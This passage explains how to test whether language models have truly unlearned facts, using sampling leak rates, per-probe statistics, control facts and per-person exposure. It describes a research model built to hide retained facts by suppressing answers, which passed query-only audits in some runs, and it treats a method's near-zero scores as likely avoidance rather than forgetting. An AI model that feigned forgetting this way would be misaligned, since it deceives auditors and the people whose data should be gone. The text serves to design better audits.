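$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If 10 of 200 answers are correct, for example, a user who asks eight times has a 34% chance of seeing the fact. The table gives the averages over all questions, in percent. BLUR-NPO is a variant of negative preference optimisation. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, repeatedly samples answers and trains against those that leak. Here it uses gradient difference for the training.

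| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| Retrained reference | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 57.0 | 83.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

The reference answers only 38% of the questions correctly at least once in eight tries, because it keeps guessing the same easy ones right. If every answer had an independent 16.9% chance of being right, it would reach 77%.

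Reisizadeh and colleagues take the rising figures as evidence that existing methods don't make models forget. This is convincing for gradient difference, which stays well above the reference. But BLUR-NPO also rises and never reaches the reference, so its increase alone isn't evidence that the model still knows the facts. The researchers count RULE's figures, which are the lowest, as success. However, the RULE model gives the right answer to only 4% of the questions within 128 tries, compared with 62% for a model that never saw the facts, so it has probably learned to avoid those answers.

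The combined count can also hide a real leak. Suppose the first name question recovers 18% of the birthplaces from the unlearned model and each of the other seven probes recovers 6%, while every probe recovers 6% from the reference. If hits are independent across probes, the combined counts are 47% for the unlearned model and 39% for the reference. The difference of 8 points has an interval of about −6 to 22, although the name question alone showed a clear leak.

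The tester should therefore also compare the models on each probe, correcting for the greater chance of a false alarm across eight comparisons. Holm's procedure, one of the corrections in evalci, requires the smallest of the eight p-values to be below $0.05/8$, or about 0.006. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equal.) For 18 birthplaces against the reference's 6, an exact person-by-person test gives a p-value of 0.0005 if all six are among the 18, which passes, and 0.023 if none are, which doesn't. Naming one or two main probes in advance avoids most of this correction. A tester who finds a promising probe by searching should try it again on people not used in the search.

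### No reference, or only questions

Without a reference, the tester needs another way to estimate the guessing rate, such as testing the model on control facts it never learned. The tester could invent another 100 people with similar names, assign them birthplaces from the same list of towns, and count how often the model produces the assigned town.

Yang and Yeung use a more sensitive version that needs the probabilities of the answers. For each fact, they take the unlearned model's loss minus the loss the model had before it learned the facts. They rank these differences for the forgotten facts against those for the controls. If the forgotten facts mostly have lower differences, the model still assigns their answers a higher probability than it should. This screen rejected the original model in all 45 runs and accepted the reference in 44.

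The ranks of four forgotten facts and four controls can be split between the two groups in 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value, from a perfect separation, is 1/70. That was too weak for Yang and Yeung, who compared up to 20 models per run. Using 16 controls instead of four lowers the minimum to 1/4,845. Extra controls add almost no work because nobody has to train a model on them.

But the controls have to be as hard to guess as the forgotten facts would be for a model that never learned them. On TOFU, the controls were much harder. The retrained reference had a loss of about 8 on new control questions but only about 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten facts, which can be partly inferred from the retained authors. The screen therefore rejected every unlearned model, good or bad. Similarly, if Dorte's brother is in the training data and also comes from Odense, using strangers with invented birthplaces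 as controls will make her birthplace seem better remembered than it is.

An auditor who can only ask questions can compare photos with names, try new wordings, reorder the options and use control people. They can also sample answers repeatedly, but the service's settings can make this useless. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked for the name of an invented author born in Tel Aviv. After negative preference optimisation, the most revealing of 128 answers gave the wrong name when the model could choose only among its most likely words, but the right one, Moshe Ben-David, when it could choose any word. The retrained reference model gave the wrong name under both settings.

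Such an auditor can prove that a fact remains, but can't rule out suppression. Yang and Yeung built a model that kept every fact but lowered the scores of the forbidden answers by a fixed amount. In 12 of 45 runs, it passed all the tests that only run the model, even though these used answer probabilities, which many services don't reveal. They argue that further training would have exposed it, because a model that still has the facts relearns them almost immediately. An outside auditor could ask the company to do that training and to run the auditor's questions on a reference.

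### The person behind the average

An 18% recovery rate could mean that every question about any of the 100 people has an 18% chance of revealing that person's birthplace. It could also mean that the model gives 18 of the birthplaces every time and never gives the other 82. If Dorte is among the 18, every question about her reveals her birthplace, which the average doesn't show.

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows how an average can hide one person's loss of privacy. Its example is an absurd defence called "name and shame", which reveals whether one particular person was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. On average the defence looks nearly perfect, and it looks better as more people are added to the test, but the named person has no privacy. Privacy can be almost as uneven in ordinary models. In an experiment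 with image classifiers, an attack identified about 4% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the images that were not in the training data, but it identified the most vulnerable training image 99.9% of the time.

Unlearning can also reduce the risk for some people while raising it for others. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) found that some methods made certain examples in the forget set easier to detect as training data and others harder, and that several retained examples also became more exposed. A tester should therefore compare each person's recovery rate before and after unlearning, including for people whose data the model keeps.

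For the birthplaces, the tester could ask about each person 50 times and rank the people by how often the model gives the right town. Some people will rank high because their towns are easy to guess, so the tester needs the same ranking for the reference models. If the unlearned model answers "Odense" for Dorte 50 times out of 50 and three reference models give that answer 2, 4 and 3 times, her birthplace is exposed, whatever the average across people is. If the reference models give it 45 times, the town can probably be guessed from her name.

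A fact that is harder to guess gives a clearer answer about one person. If the fact to be forgotten is Dorte's nine-digit document number, the tester can mix it with 999 random numbers of the same form and see which one the model assigns the highest probability. A model without the fact would rank hers first about once in 1,000 tests. Across all 100 people, such a model would produce at least one false alarm about one time in ten, so if only one person's number ranks first, it is worth repeating that test with new random numbers.

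*Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) compares randomly chosen forget sets with sets built from the rarest personal details, because random choice can understate the risk to people whose details are unusual. A test that uses only common names and large cities may miss the people who are easiest to expose, so some of the 100 invented people should have rare names and come from small villages. The tester should report results for this group separately.
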